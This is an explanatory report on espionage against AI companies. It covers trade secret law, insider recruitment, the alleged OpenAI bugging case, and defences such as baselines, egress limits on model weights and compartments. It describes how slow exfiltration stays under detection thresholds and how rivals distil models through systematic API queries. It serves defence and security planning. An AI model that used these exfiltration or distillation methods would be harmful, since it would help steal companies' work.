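# Corporate espionage against AI companies: slow theft, compromised insiders and how to detect access that looks normal

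## What corporate espionage against an AI company is

Corporate espionage is taking a company's confidential information without its consent, for the benefit of a competitor or a foreign state. AI companies have much the same things to lose as other firms, such as customer lists, unannounced prices and product plans, but they also hold some assets specific to AI. The most valuable is probably a model's weights, the file of numbers that training produces. Training a leading model is very expensive, but anyone who copies the weights can run the model without paying for the training. The methods behind the model are also valuable, including its design, the choice of training data and the record of which experiments failed. A rival who learns about the failures can avoid repeating them.

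Competitors learn much of what they know about each other lawfully. A company may read a rival's price list, study its published papers, try its products and hire its engineers. Businesses call this competitive intelligence. The company being studied may not welcome it, but that doesn't make it theft.

### Where research ends and theft begins

In US law, the line depends on the term "trade secret". Congress defined it in the Economic Espionage Act of 1996 and adjusted the definition in the Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016, which also let owners sue in federal court. The current text, in the United States Code's *Definitions* (2021), covers nearly any financial, business, scientific, technical or engineering information, in any form. But the owner must have taken "reasonable measures to keep such information secret", and the information must have economic value because others who could profit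 from it don't generally know it and can't readily find it out by proper means.

A trade secret must derive value from certain people not knowing it. Until 2016 those people were "the public", but Congress changed this to people who could profit from disclosing or using the information. That is a stricter test for an AI company. Hardly anyone in the general public knows how to keep thousands of chips working on one training run, but if engineers at every rival laboratory know a technique for doing it, the company using it can't call it a secret. However, a combination of information can be a secret, according to *Trade Secret—Defined (18 U.S.C. § 1839(3))*, a model jury instruction from the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers California. So a customer list could plausibly qualify even if each name on it appears in some press release, as long as the full list has value and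 competitors couldn't easily compile it themselves.

The owner of a trade secret must take reasonable measures to protect it. A company that lets every employee open every file and marks nothing as confidential may find after a theft that it had no trade secret in law. The measures don't have to succeed, though. *EU Trade Secrets Directive*, by the law firm Winston & Strawn, describes a case in which the court found the owner's precautions sufficient despite a security breach. US prosecutors likewise need not show that nobody ever disclosed the secret, as the Ninth Circuit notes in its comment on the instruction.

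The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2016/943 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2016) sets nearly the same test. It defines a trade secret as information that people in the relevant field don't generally know or have ready access to, that has commercial value because it is secret, and that its lawful holder has taken reasonable steps to keep secret. According to the preamble, trade secrets can include information about customers and suppliers, business plans and market research, as well as technology.

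A competitor can acquire a secret lawfully, so whether it was stolen depends on how the competitor got it. The United States Code counts theft, bribery, misrepresentation and electronic espionage as "improper means", along with breaking a duty of secrecy or inducing someone else to break one. A rival who pays an engineer to photograph a secret design has therefore stolen a trade secret. The Code excludes reverse engineering and independent derivation, so a rival who buys a product and works out how it was built by studying its behaviour has not stolen a trade secret by doing so, though the rival may have broken a contract. Liability also extends to anyone who receives the material and knew or had reason to know that the supplier got it improperly, so a competitor can't avoid liability just by buying a stolen design through a middleman and asking no questions.

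Hiring is the hardest case to classify. The European directive's opening article, *Subject matter and scope*, leaves employees free to use skill and experience "honestly acquired" in their ordinary work. An engineer who has spent four years training large models may take that ability to a new employer, but not the old employer's files. A good deal of what people remember falls between skill and files, and here the US wording about inducing a breach of duty helps. A company may lawfully recruit an engineer for skill, but not on the understanding that the engineer will bring the old employer's training recipe. Lawful and unlawful hires can look identical from outside, so a defender has little to gain from treating every departure to a competitor as theft.

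Economic espionage has a narrower meaning in US law than in everyday use. The United States Code's *Economic espionage* (2021) requires the offender to take a trade secret "intending or knowing that the offense will benefit" a foreign government, foreign instrumentality or foreign agent. Even an ordinary-looking company can be a foreign instrumentality if a foreign government substantially owns, controls, sponsors or dominates it, but a private company doesn't qualify merely by being foreign. The Ninth Circuit's *Economic Espionage (18 U.S.C. § 1831)* lists this requirement first among the elements that prosecutors must prove beyond reasonable doubt. Theft for a purely commercial rival is also a crime, under a neighbouring section of the same chapter, but carries a lower maximum sentence.

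The section covers unauthorised copying, photographing, downloading and uploading, as well as attempts, so prosecutors don't have to wait until a file reaches another country. A jury convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, under this law. An individual faces up to 15 years in prison and a fine of up to $5 million. For an organisation, the maximum fine is $10 million or three times the secret's value to that organisation, whichever is greater, and that value includes the research costs it avoided. If a stolen design saved a rival $200 million of research, the maximum fine would be at least $600 million.

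### Thieves who already have access

For someone protecting the company, it is more useful to sort thieves by the access they hold than by whether they work for a competitor or a government, because both can use the same routes in. Which of the two a thief works for matters much more to a lawyer.

An insider is anyone with authorised access, such as an employee, contractor or supplier, who misuses it or is used by others. Insiders don't always know they are helping with espionage. For example, an engineer who explains a design to a friendly consultant may believe the conversation is harmless.

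In an account takeover, an outsider uses an employee's login. Usually the employee doesn't know, but if the employee sold or lent the password, they are an insider too. In either case, the company's records list everything the outsider does under the employee's name.

The remaining thief is a competitor who signs up as a customer. AI companies often sell access to their models through an application programming interface (API), which lets a customer's software send questions automatically. A competitor can send a very large number of questions and train its own model on the answers, a method called distillation. The weights stay with the company, and no employee does anything wrong. The newsletter piece *The China Clause* (CTB with Zhou Zhou, 2026) reports that Anthropic has told investors that third parties have tried to copy, distil or extract its models, including by systematic API queries.

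Distillation is much less clearly trade secret theft than stealing a file is. The company sold the answers, and studying a purchased product looks like reverse engineering, which the statute permits. A competitor who opened the accounts under false names has a weaker defence, because the statute lists misrepresentation as an improper means. But a false name doesn't by itself make the answers secret, and the company would still have to identify the secret that the competitor acquired.

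These thieves all have permission to enter, or appear to. Firewalls, passwords and badge readers are designed to keep out people without permission, so they let in an insider, someone using a hijacked account or a paying customer. Encryption does little against them either, because the system decrypts a file for any authorised user who opens it. A company can and should reduce the number of people with access, but it can't remove everyone's access, because somebody has to open the model design to work on it.

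So the defender has to judge how people use their access and look for exfiltration, which means moving information out of an organisation without permission. A sudden bulk download is fairly easy to notice. Slow exfiltration is harder to notice because the thief spreads the copying over weeks or months, in amounts too small to stand out on any one day.

Suppose an engineer opens about 200 internal documents on a typical working day, and this number often varies by 40 in either direction for innocent reasons such as a deadline or a day of meetings. If the engineer opened five more each day to steal them, the increase would not stand out from the normal variation. Over 120 working days, that adds up to 600 documents, which could contain most of what a rival would want to know about a product. An alarm set at 400 documents a day would not go off during the theft, and one set at 205 would flag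 a large share of honest engineers every day.

To better detect theft by someone with valid access, a defender needs a baseline, a statistical description of what a person or account normally does, including how many files they access, for which projects, at what hours and from which machines. In principle, baselines make small departures visible, but they also flag many people whose work has changed for ordinary reasons. Much of the difficulty is in telling these people apart from thieves.

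*Anthropic is probably not meeting its RSP security*, a critical post on the forum LessWrong, reproduces the security standard that Anthropic had set itself by 2025 for protecting the weights of its more capable models. The standard was meant to stop attackers including corporate espionage teams and Anthropic's own employees. Anthropic promised controls against "basic insider risk" but put "sophisticated or state-compromised insiders" out of scope. It revised the policy in February 2026, so this wording is no longer current. The exclusion was a reasonable admission, because companies are least likely to stop a patient insider who has a foreign government's help, and few of them say so in writing.

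### How worried the companies are

AI companies have quickly increased their hiring for counterintelligence, the work of finding and stopping spies. *The hottest job in AI right now may be counterintelligence* (Ma, 2026) reports figures that Reuters compiled from Revelio Labs, a workforce data firm. Anthropic hired nine people for these roles in 2024, 14 in 2025 and 33 in 2026 up to mid-November. OpenAI hired nine in 2025 and 22 in 2026, and the chip designer Nvidia hired 16 in 2026. Most salaries for these roles are between $200,000 and $500,000.

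The figures came out just after Jensen Huang lost his post as Nvidia's chief executive over a relationship with a woman whom US officials suspect of spying for China. (Nvidia's board doesn't think company secrets were compromised, and China denies any espionage.) A month earlier, police had arrested an OpenAI engineer accused of planting a listening device in a conference room. The companies seem to have been worried for some time before these stories, since Anthropic's numbers were already rising in 2025 and nearly all of the 2026 hires must have come before the Nvidia affair became public.

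Some of the money goes into guarding against the companies' own staff. *AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage* (Constantin, 2026) summarises *Financial Times* reporting that Anthropic has recruited from the US intelligence community for "internal risk" roles. OpenAI has hired from the CIA and closes off parts of its offices with turnstiles and "tented spaces". At Meta, even senior vice-presidents need advance approval to visit the building that houses the Superintelligence Lab.

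Anthropic also describes the threat in its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed on October 26. US law requires this disclosure before a company sells shares to the public, and errors in it can have serious consequences. Constantin reports that, in a version of the filing, the company said it has been, and expects to go on being, "targeted by individuals seeking employment under false identities". It also warned that state-backed actors and competitors could pressure staff after they join. CTB with Zhou Zhou add that the filing describes model weights as high-value targets for state-sponsored espionage and theft.

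A sentence in these filings about what competitors "could" do is weak evidence, because lawyers tend to include every risk they can think of in case shareholders sue over one that the company left out. Anthropic's section on risks runs to about 69,800 words, against 15,600 in Meta's, according to Mills (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks*. The sentence about false identities is better evidence, since it reports something that has already happened and the company is answerable for its truth. But it describes only attempts. It doesn't give the number of applicants or establish that any of them got a job or took a file.

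The hiring figures have a similar weakness. They measure concern, which can grow faster or slower than theft. They also don't adjust for company growth. A firm that triples its staff will hire more people for most functions, so without headcounts nobody can tell whether security's share has grown. The figures also depend a good deal on which jobs Revelio counts as counterintelligence.

Defenders would most like to know the base rate, the share of all people or accounts that are stealing. No one knows it, because undetected thefts aren't counted. More investigators will probably find more cases, so the published total could rise in a year when actual theft fell.

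A defender has to work without that number, and the order of the work matters. The first step is to decide what is worth protecting and who needs to see it, because every later step is easier when 40 people can open a file than when 4,000 can. The defender then turns to the people and accounts that have access. After that, it makes sense to record what normal use looks like, add up small departures from it, and plant decoys, which are false documents that nobody has an honest reason to open. A company that sells access to its models also has to watch its customers. Investigation comes last, but it depends on records that the company must start keeping long before it suspects anyone.

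## Deciding what to protect and who may see it

A company can't guard every file equally closely and still get its work done, so it has to rank its secrets. The ranking depends on what a rival could do with each secret, how long it stays useful, and how many employees need it every day. It also depends on file size, because some defences work only on large files.

### What a rival would want

A rival's sales staff can learn from a customer list who signs each contract, what each customer buys and when each contract ends. The list probably stays useful for a year or two, until many of the contacts have changed jobs. The sales pipeline, the record of deals still under negotiation, is more valuable but becomes outdated faster, since an entry is worth little once the customer has signed. Sales, support, billing and finance staff use these records daily, so the company can't simply block access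 to them.

Many AI companies publish their standard prices but keep their discounts secret. A rival who knows that a large customer pays 30% below the list price can offer 32% off and avoid cutting its price more than necessary. The lowest price that sales staff may accept is even more useful to a rival, and it can be passed on in one sentence. This information stays useful until the next renewal or price change. Fewer employees need to know the discounts than need the customer list, because a support engineer can fix a customer's problem without knowing what the customer pays.

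Stolen product plans let a rival copy a feature early or time its own launch to spoil the company's. The plans lose most of their value on launch day, so the company has to keep them secret for only a few months. But during those months designers, engineers, marketing staff, lawyers and outside partners all need parts of them.

A model's design and training methods can stay valuable for much longer. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), a report for the research institute RAND, cites an estimate that better algorithms halved the computing power needed for a given level of performance about every eight months from 2012 to 2023. At that rate, a company whose methods are a year out of date needs nearly three times as much computing power as its rivals to get the same result. Stolen methods could close that gap and would also help with every later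 model, whereas stolen weights provide only one model.

One of their examples is reinforcement learning from human feedback, a method that uses people's ratings of a model's answers to improve the model. A rival that stole it before publication could have made each of its later models more useful, but would still have needed chips, data and skilled engineers to build them. Fewer thieves can therefore use a training method than can use a finished model.

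Brass-Gershovich and colleagues put the useful life of a method at anything from weeks to years, depending on how soon something better replaces it and how soon somebody else discovers it. A rival may also work out parts of a design from the model's public behaviour. A small research team can keep some methods to itself, but many are useless until the engineers who run the training know them too.

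Stolen weights are useful at once but lose value quickly. If the eight-month estimate still holds, the computing power needed to train an equally good model falls by nearly two-thirds in a year, so year-old weights save a thief much less computing power than new ones. Almost nobody in the company needs to copy the weights. Thousands of employees may use the model every day, but they send questions to the servers that hold it.

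The sizes in this table are illustrative round numbers, not measurements from any company. The last column gives the time a thief would need to steal each item at 1 MB a day, less than the size of a typical phone photo.

| Target | Assumption | Size | Time at 1 MB a day |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Customer list | 5,000 customers at 400 bytes each | 2 MB | 2 days |
| Product plan | About 10,000 words of text | 60 KB | Under 2 hours |
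| Key design choices of a model | About 800 words of text | 5 KB | About 7 minutes |
| Model weights | A trillion parameters at 2 bytes each | 2 TB | About 5,500 years |

Discounts would add perhaps ten bytes per customer to the customer list. Complete training code is larger than a summary of the design, but 50,000 lines at 40 bytes each come to only 2 MB.

The case of Linwei Ding, a convicted Google engineer, is an example. He took more than two thousand pages about Google's chips and supercomputing software in roughly a year, according to the US Department of Justice's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage and Theft of Confidential AI Technology* (2026). At 3 KB of text per page, that is about 6 MB. The actual files were probably larger, since design documents contain diagrams, but they would still have been tiny compared with a set of model weights.

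### What egress limits can protect

An egress limit is a cap on how much data may leave a system in a given time. Anthropic's *Activating ASL-3 Protections*, published in May 2025, describes the company's first version. Anthropic restricts the flow of data out of the computing environments that hold its model weights, and its security systems can block traffic when they detect unusual bandwidth use. The size of the weights helps the defender, because a thief can't get them out quickly without using a lot of bandwidth.

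If the cap is 10 GB a day, a thief would need 200 days to send out the 2 TB of weights in the table, even using the whole allowance every day. That gives the company more than six months to notice. A model a quarter of the size could be stolen in 50 days, so the company should base the cap on its smallest valuable model.

Delaying theft of the customer list for 200 days would require a cap of 10 KB a day, which is smaller than many ordinary emails and too low for anyone to work under. So egress limits can do a great deal to protect weights, but almost nothing to protect any other target in the table. A design secret doesn't even have to leave as data. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues say that some of the field's most important ideas, such as the attention mechanism in the transformer (the design behind most language models), are compact enough to leak through an overheard phone call.

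Even for weights, the limit is harder to apply than the arithmetic suggests, because a company that sells access to its model has to let the answers out. If it sends 100 million answers a day at 2 KB each, that is 200 GB, or 20 times the cap in the example. The company therefore has to measure each kind of traffic separately and know what normally travels where. Anthropic found that to build its limits, it had to learn how data was leaving its systems. It called the limits "preliminary" and expected to reach rates so low that a thief would struggle to finish before somebody noticed, but it didn't claim to have done so.

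The limit also doesn't protect copies kept elsewhere. In *Security*, a talk on data centres and model weights published by the research organisation FAR.AI, the speaker says developers sometimes still keep weights on researchers' own laptops. A person can carry a laptop out of the building without sending any data through the company's network. A company has to remove those copies before it sets the limit.

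### Deciding who may see the rest

The main way to protect customer records, plans and methods is to reduce the number of people who can see them. This starts with classification, which requires each body of information to have an owner who decides how much harm its loss would do. A few labels are enough if software can act on them, for example by refusing to copy a file with the highest label to an outside address. Labels should also expire, because employees learn to ignore them when a product plan still carries the top label a year after launch.

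The owner then divides the information into compartments, each open only to named people who need it. This is fairly easy for customer records. A salesperson with 80 customers can work from 80 records, which take up 32 KB of the 2 MB at 400 bytes each. A thief would need more user accounts or more accomplices to steal the rest.

Research is harder to divide. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues suggest possible boundaries, such as separating the design of new models from the processing of training data, or current capabilities from future research. They illustrate the problem with an invented company whose training team has found a recipe that uses much less computing power than its competitors need. Dr. Chen, on the data team, has to know how the recipe's efficiency depends on the choice of data.

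If the company has no compartments, a colleague pastes the whole recipe into a chat channel that dozens of employees can read, and Chen downloads it to a laptop. An attacker then needs only one of those employees' accounts to steal it. A hacker reportedly broke into OpenAI's internal messaging system in 2023 and obtained private information about its technology, according to the newsletter article *Closing the AI Security Gap*.

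In a company where teams share only what others need, the head of the training team sends Chen a summary of how efficiency varies with the data. In a stricter version, the company also logs the transfer and raises an alert because the two teams have never exchanged material before. A stricter version still gives each team its own encryption keys, so an attacker who controls all of the data team's servers can't read the recipe. In the strictest version, the teams work in separate buildings and Chen doesn't know who is on the other team.

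Most of the improvement seems to come from the easiest step. Chen never needed the recipe, only the answer to one question about it, and a manager could see that without any special technology. The later steps matter when the thief is more capable or when managers forget.

Compartments also have to apply to a company's AI tools. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues warn that an internal coding assistant with access to the whole codebase may show restricted material to an employee who isn't cleared for it. If Chen could get the recipe by asking such an assistant, the access list would not protect it. An assistant should therefore be able to read only what the person using it may read.

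Access lists go out of date unless somebody maintains them. When an engineer moves to a new team, the new manager asks for the access the engineer now needs, but nobody has the same incentive to remove the old access. An engineer who has moved four times may be able to open the files of five teams. The remedy is to remove all of a person's access whenever they change roles, then grant what the new role requires. Contractors need the same treatment. *Closing the AI Security Gap* describes a reported breach in April 2026 in which a contractor's access let an unauthorised group use an Anthropic model that the company had not released to the public.

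Access to the most sensitive material should require a stated reason and a second person's approval, and it should expire when the task is done. This stops an insider who acts alone, or an outsider who has taken over one employee's account. It works only if the approver understands the request and feels free to refuse it. An approver who receives 50 requests a day will probably approve all of them, and so will one who reports to the person asking.

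### RAND's security levels

A company also has to decide how far to take these measures. *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), by Nevo, Karpur and colleagues at RAND, defines the five security levels usually used for this. Each level corresponds to a kind of attacker, described by the people, time and money available for one operation. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues used the same kinds of attacker and worked out what protecting methods and designs would require at each level. This table combines the two.

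| Level | Attacker it should stop | Compartments for methods and designs |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | An amateur with several days and up to $1,000 | None |
| 2 | One professional with several weeks and up to $10,000 | Informal sharing with those who need to know |
| 3 | Ten professionals with several months and up to $1 million, or an insider | Named compartments with access lists, their own confidentiality agreements and logged transfers |
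| 4 | 100 specialists with a year, up to $10 million and a state's support | Separate encryption keys, and two people's approval for the most sensitive material |
| 5 | 1,000 specialists with years, up to $1 billion and a state's support | Separate buildings and suppliers, and no employee in two of the top compartments |

A company can choose different levels for different assets. It might aim to protect its weights at level 4 and its methods at level 2 if it thinks attackers are more likely to go after the weights.

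Level 3 covers both criminal groups and insiders. Nevo and colleagues put them together because defending against them costs about the same, although the measures differ. An employee planted by a foreign government is a harder problem, which Brass-Gershovich and colleagues take up at level 4. Even there, they expect detection to remain difficult. Level 4 compartments should restrict such a person to one subject, so that a company that fails to find its spy loses one set of secrets instead of all of them.

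These levels are based on expert judgement. For the 2026 report, 20 specialists rated the feasibility of 44 attack methods and how well defences would work against each. The researchers adjusted the levels to fit those ratings, but didn't measure whether companies at level 3 lose fewer secrets than companies at level 2. The specialists worried most about human sources, including employees who accidentally give things away in conversation. Their concern is plausible, but the ratings can't confirm it.

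One commentator's estimate, in *Closing the AI Security Gap*, puts the leading AI companies at roughly level 3. If that's right, they should be able to stop an ordinary dishonest employee but not one backed by a capable intelligence service. A company could also be at level 3 for its weights and much lower for its sales records. *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, published in 2026, is the first version of a detailed standard for the top level, meaning data centres that could plausibly withstand the most capable states.

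### What the laboratories do

OpenAI's "tented spaces" apply to its offices a practice it first used for projects. The Decoder's *OpenAI is ramping up security to prevent rivals from copying its advanced AI models* reports that when the company developed o1 in 2024, under the codename Strawberry, staff could discuss the project only with colleagues who had clearance for it. According to SiliconANGLE (2025), OpenAI also separated the code and data, and it blocked internal systems from the internet unless someone approved the connection. Constantin reports that by November 2026 its private and public meeting rooms were in different areas with different access rules. Walls and turnstiles help keep conversations private, which egress limits can't do.

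Meta's closed building follows the same logic. The rule sensibly covers senior vice-presidents, since high rank doesn't mean someone needs to see a model's design.

Anthropic has published more about its internal controls. In October 2024 it described plans, some already in effect, for several clearance levels and role-based permissions. These covered training techniques as well as weights, according to the policy history kept by Anthropic (2026). Researchers would get tools that let them work without direct access to the weights. Anyone who needed direct access would have to use a hardware security key, give a reason and get another employee's approval, and the access would be temporary. By May 2025 Anthropic had put two-person approval into effect as one of more than 100 security controls aimed mainly at non-state attackers.

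In the same month, Anthropic changed its security standard to exclude sophisticated insiders. The standard had previously excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders", so after the change it also no longer covered skilled employees stealing for a commercial rival.

The current version, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in effect since July, treats insiders differently. Anthropic promises to keep protections at least as strong as the 2025 ones. It also plans to collect logs of all critical AI development in one place and have AI search them for security threats, including worrying behaviour by employees and AI systems. For companies whose AI can do the work of their whole research staff, the policy recommends security for model weights at about RAND's level 4 and controls that would hold even against malicious insiders with the highest access, "up to and including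 the company's CEO".

But the strongest part of this is a recommendation to the whole industry, and Anthropic says it can't commit to following it alone. The policy also deals with catastrophic risks, such as someone using a stolen model to make weapons, so it offers little reassurance about customer lists or product plans. The published accounts of all three companies come from the companies themselves or from unnamed people who spoke to reporters. They describe the companies' stated controls but not how often an approver refuses a request, which would be better evidence that the controls work.

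### What compartments cost

The early version of OpenAI's compartment system made some employees' work very difficult. "You either had everything or nothing," one person told the *Financial Times*, as quoted in Maginative's *Inside OpenAI's Security Lockdown*. OpenAI has since refined the system. The complaint points to the common design error of creating a few large compartments because they are easier to administer. An employee who needs one fact then has to join the whole project or go without, and every person who joins makes the compartment less useful.

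Well-drawn compartments also slow research down, because good ideas often combine work from several teams. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues expect the friction to become noticeable at level 3 and to reshape how a company operates at levels 4 and 5. The specialists they consulted mostly agreed about the drawbacks but disagreed about whether the protection justified them. Only one of the 20 listed AI research as an area of expertise, while four listed security engineering and four listed security leadership, so the group was better placed to judge attacks than how much research a company would lose by preventing them.

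Secrecy can hide mistakes too. In the invented company, Chen has to trust a summary. If its author misunderstood the question or left out an awkward result, Chen's team might spend months preparing the wrong data, and nobody outside the training team could catch the error. Two teams may also run the same failed experiment because neither can read the other's notes.

Anthropic accepts some extra exposure to reduce this problem. It promises to give at least 200 employees the unredacted versions of its reports on the risks of its models, partly so that they can object if the public version leaves out something important. All full-time employees can also read the full text of its *Frontier Safety Roadmap* (2026), including passages removed from the public version because they might reveal too much about the company's defences to attackers. A planted employee could read those passages too, but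 Anthropic seems to have judged that having hundreds of honest readers justifies the risk. That is reasonable for a document about safety plans, but it would be unwise for a training recipe.

Broad access also makes a leak harder to investigate. If 4,000 people could open a stolen file and the access records don't narrow the list, all 4,000 are suspects. An investigator who needs one working day to rule out each person would take about 16 years, compared with two months for a compartment of 40. The drawback of a small compartment is that a recruiter who gets its membership list knows whom to approach, so the company should restrict access to that list as well.

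Restricting access hinders work much more for some targets than for others, so a single policy for the whole company makes little sense. Limiting salespeople to their own accounts hardly hinders work, and neither does keeping weights on servers where no one person can copy them. Product plans justify tight control for the few months before launch. Research methods are harder to decide on, but the strictest compartments should probably go to the few that would give a rival a large advantage, that outsiders can't infer from the product, and that competitors are unlikely to discover within a year. For most other research, sharing a summary instead of the full document gives much of the protection and hinders work far less.

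## Employees who are recruited, planted or about to leave

Even when a company limits access to a few people, a competitor or foreign state may try to recruit one of them by offering money, threatening relatives, exploiting a grievance or building a friendship. It can also have its own agent apply for a job, or hire away an employee who brings files along. A company that only checks criminal records before hiring will miss most of these cases, because they usually begin after the employee is hired.

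### Money, pressure and grievance

Recruiters who pay employees for information tend to begin with a legal offer. The US Justice Department described the steps in its case against Yanjun Xu, an officer of China's Ministry of State Security. Xu used false names to approach engineers at aviation companies and invited them to China, often to give a university talk. The hosts covered the travel and paid a stipend. An engineer from GE Aviation accepted such an invitation in 2017. Xu later asked for technical details, and then for a list of the files on the engineer's work computer. By then the engineer and the company were working with the FBI. Belgian police arrested Xu in 2018, and a US jury convicted him in 2021.

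Someone in the engineer's position has already taken money by the time anyone asks for a secret, which makes the request harder to refuse and more embarrassing to report to the employer. Colleagues may hear about a paid talk or a consulting job, or notice the person asking about projects outside their own work. Records may show sponsored travel that the employee never declared. Sudden wealth, a traditional warning sign, is a poor one at AI companies because an honest engineer can also become rich quickly by selling shares.

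As a countermeasure, companies usually require employees to declare outside paid work and any trip that somebody else pays for. The company should approve most of these requests, since people stop asking if the answer is always no. It then knows whom to brief before a trip and talk to afterwards.

Employees may report a bribe even when it is very large. In 2020 a Russian, Egor Kriuchkov, offered a Tesla employee $1 million to put malicious software on the company's network. The employee told Tesla, which told the FBI, and Kriuchkov pleaded guilty the following year. Kriuchkov's group wanted to extort money rather than help a competitor, but a rival could make the same kind of offer. The software company Rippling accuses its rival Deel of paying a Rippling employee as an informant, which Deel denies. Monitoring software could not have detected Kriuchkov's offer because he made it in person,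 so Tesla depended on the employee to report it.

That willingness is harder to count on when the pressure falls on relatives. A state may start by having an official or a family friend ask for a small favour, and only later mention a parent's job or a brother's passport. Colleagues might notice that the employee seems frightened or travels home unexpectedly, but a family illness could explain either. Often only the employee can tell the company what is happening, and they will probably keep quiet if reporting it means losing their job. A company can promise in advance to keep paying anyone who reports such pressure, help them get legal advice, and move them off sensitive work temporarily without treating them as a suspect. Anthropic's warning to investors about pressure on staff would be more reassuring if it came with such a promise.

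Some insiders act without being paid or threatened. They may feel more loyal to another country or cause than to their employer, or want revenge for a lost promotion. In *Application of the Critical-Path Method to Evaluate Insider Risks* (2015), Eric Shaw and Laura Sellers describe a common sequence in which a person with an existing vulnerability comes under stress and begins to behave in ways that worry colleagues. The organisation then responds badly, for example by ignoring the problem or humiliating the person. Managers and human resources staff usually see these signs before security staff do.

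Many employees are angry about a promotion at some point, and hardly any of them become spies. A grievance is therefore only a weak reason to suspect theft, though a manager still has good reason to address it. Loyalty is even harder to observe. If a company tries to measure it through political opinions, staff will mostly learn to hide them, so it is better to monitor what people do with restricted material.

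### Relationships that turn to business

A recruiter may spend months on a friendship or romance before mentioning work. Such a relationship may justify an investigation, but it doesn't establish that the employee shared company secrets.

Eric O'Neill, a former FBI counterintelligence operative whom Ma quotes, says such approaches can begin at a conference, through a business introduction or on a dating app. The signs include a relationship that moves unusually fast, repeated questions about sensitive business, requests to meet influential colleagues and encouragement to keep secrets. An ambitious new acquaintance might also do most of these things. The request for secrecy is probably the most useful sign, because someone with an honest commercial interest has little reason to make it.

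O'Neill warns that by the time security staff raise a concern, the executive may be emotionally invested and unwilling to listen. The company should therefore decide in advance who can intervene. If the head of security reports only to the chief executive, nobody can easily investigate the chief executive's own contacts. Letting the head of security also report directly to the board solves that problem, and the executive can agree to this long before any particular contact is in question.

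### The recording device at OpenAI

Most of the public detail about suspected insiders at AI companies comes from a case that has not yet reached trial. The Department of Justice's *Saudi National Arrested for Installing Surreptitious Audio Recording Device at OpenAI* (2026) describes the complaint against Abdulrahman Alfozan, a 35-year-old Saudi engineer who joined OpenAI in July 2025. He has pleaded not guilty.

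According to the complaint, OpenAI staff found an audio recorder on or about September 30, 2026, concealed by toilet paper in a USB port on the back of a television in an executive conference room in San Francisco. People often discussed unpublished research, product plans and business deals in the room. OpenAI concluded that someone had installed the recorder on or about September 28 and that its contents were encrypted. Security cameras had filmed Alfozan near the room on several earlier dates, although he had no authority to use it or attend meetings there.

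The complaint also alleges that, about six weeks before the installation, Alfozan asked an internal OpenAI assistant which meeting rooms held six or more people, which ones hosted important meetings and where outside partners usually met (Gioino, 2026, *FBI says an OpenAI engineer used his wife's AI chatbot*). In late September, prosecutors say, he used a chatbot account linked to his wife to get help building a recorder. The complaint doesn't charge her.

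OpenAI had no camera in the room when the recorder was placed there. After the recorder was discovered, the company worked with the FBI, and the room had a camera by October 5. That day, the complaint says, the camera filmed Alfozan checking behind the television. He also left a bag in a printer room, where security staff found and removed a second recording board. After collecting the bag, he sent the company a list of missing items that included cash and headphones but not the board. The FBI arrested him on October 9.

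Prosecutors charged him with one count of using, or trying to use, a device to intercept conversations, which carries up to five years in prison. They have not charged him with stealing trade secrets, and the recorder may not help them do so, because OpenAI couldn't recover or decrypt any file on its memory card.

ABC News' *Ex-OpenAI worker accused of bugging conference room planned to fly* (2026) reports that prosecutors made wider allegations when they argued that Alfozan should stay in jail. They said he was in "frequent communication" with a member of the Saudi royal family, who repeatedly tried to recruit him to an AI venture in Saudi Arabia. He allegedly replied that he wouldn't leave OpenAI until his shares had vested. Prosecutors also said he had a one-way ticket to Saudi Arabia for October 12, and that a Saudi military official had paid for his wife and son to leave after the arrest.

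The defence has an innocent explanation for most of this. His lawyers say he bought the tickets more than two weeks before the alleged installation, and that the family planned to spend his paternity leave in Saudi Arabia and then return. He had lived in the US for 15 years and had a citizenship interview scheduled for November. According to the defence's account in 凤凰网's *OpenAI会议室窃听案* (2026), a Chinese summary of *Wall Street Journal* reporting, his wife left because of a visa problem, and the military official is her brother-in-law.

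Judge Alex Tse refused bail on October 19. Ortutay and Marcelo's *Ex-OpenAI worker accused of bugging conference room planned to fly* (2026) reports that he wondered whether the Saudi government would repay Alfozan if he fled and lost his bail money. On November 24, Tse released him on a $1 million bond. Alfozan was to pay half, and three friends guaranteed the rest, according to the Deccan Chronicle's *US Judge Orders Release of Saudi Engineer in OpenAI Case* (2026). Bot Mutiny's *Judge Allows Release of Alfozan, Accused of Bugging OpenAI Conference Room* (2026) reports that the defence had argued that prosecutors admitted finding "no new evidence" that he was stealing trade secrets or acting as a Saudi agent. Prosecutors replied that the investigation wasn't over. "There is no spy story that we're talking about right now," the judge said, as quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Saudi ex-OpenAI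 engineer granted bail in alleged spying case*.

By then prosecutors were also alleging that Alfozan had uploaded files to Dropbox and photographed confidential ones, according to Moon (2026), in *OpenAI employee who secretly recorded meetings allegedly affiliated with the Saudi government*. *Prosecutors Seek to Jail Saudi Engineer Accused of Bugging OpenAI HQ* (2026), from the local site Focal News, reports a further claim that investigators found dozens of recordings of meetings, some with AI-written transcripts that he had sorted by date and content. If prosecutors can produce those recordings in court, they will have much stronger evidence than a memory card nobody can read. They would still have to connect the recordings to a foreign government, and a job offer from Saudi contacts doesn't do that, since AI engineers get a lot of job offers.

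On November 25 prosecutors asked the court to put Alfozan back in custody, and a hearing was set for December 3, according to KQED's *Federal Prosecutors Want to Revoke Release of Alleged OpenAI Spy*. His lawyer says Alfozan has followed all the conditions of his release. The trial is due to start on January 20, 2027, according to Constantin's *Ex-OpenAI engineer in bugging case faces January trial* (2026).

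Even if every allegation is true, OpenAI would have had trouble acting much earlier. People ask about meeting rooms every day, so an alarm on such questions would be useless. The camera footage was more suspicious, because it placed Alfozan near the room on ten days in September, but somebody would have had to compare it with the list of people allowed in to see the pattern. Locking such rooms between meetings and inspecting them often can protect a company better.

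### Applicants under false names

Planting someone takes longer than recruiting an employee, but the plant never has to be persuaded to steal. The best-documented false applicants are North Korean IT workers, who take remote jobs under stolen or borrowed identities and send much of their pay to their government. An accomplice in the US often receives the company laptop and keeps it running at home, so the worker appears to be there. Investigators call a house full of these laptops a laptop farm.

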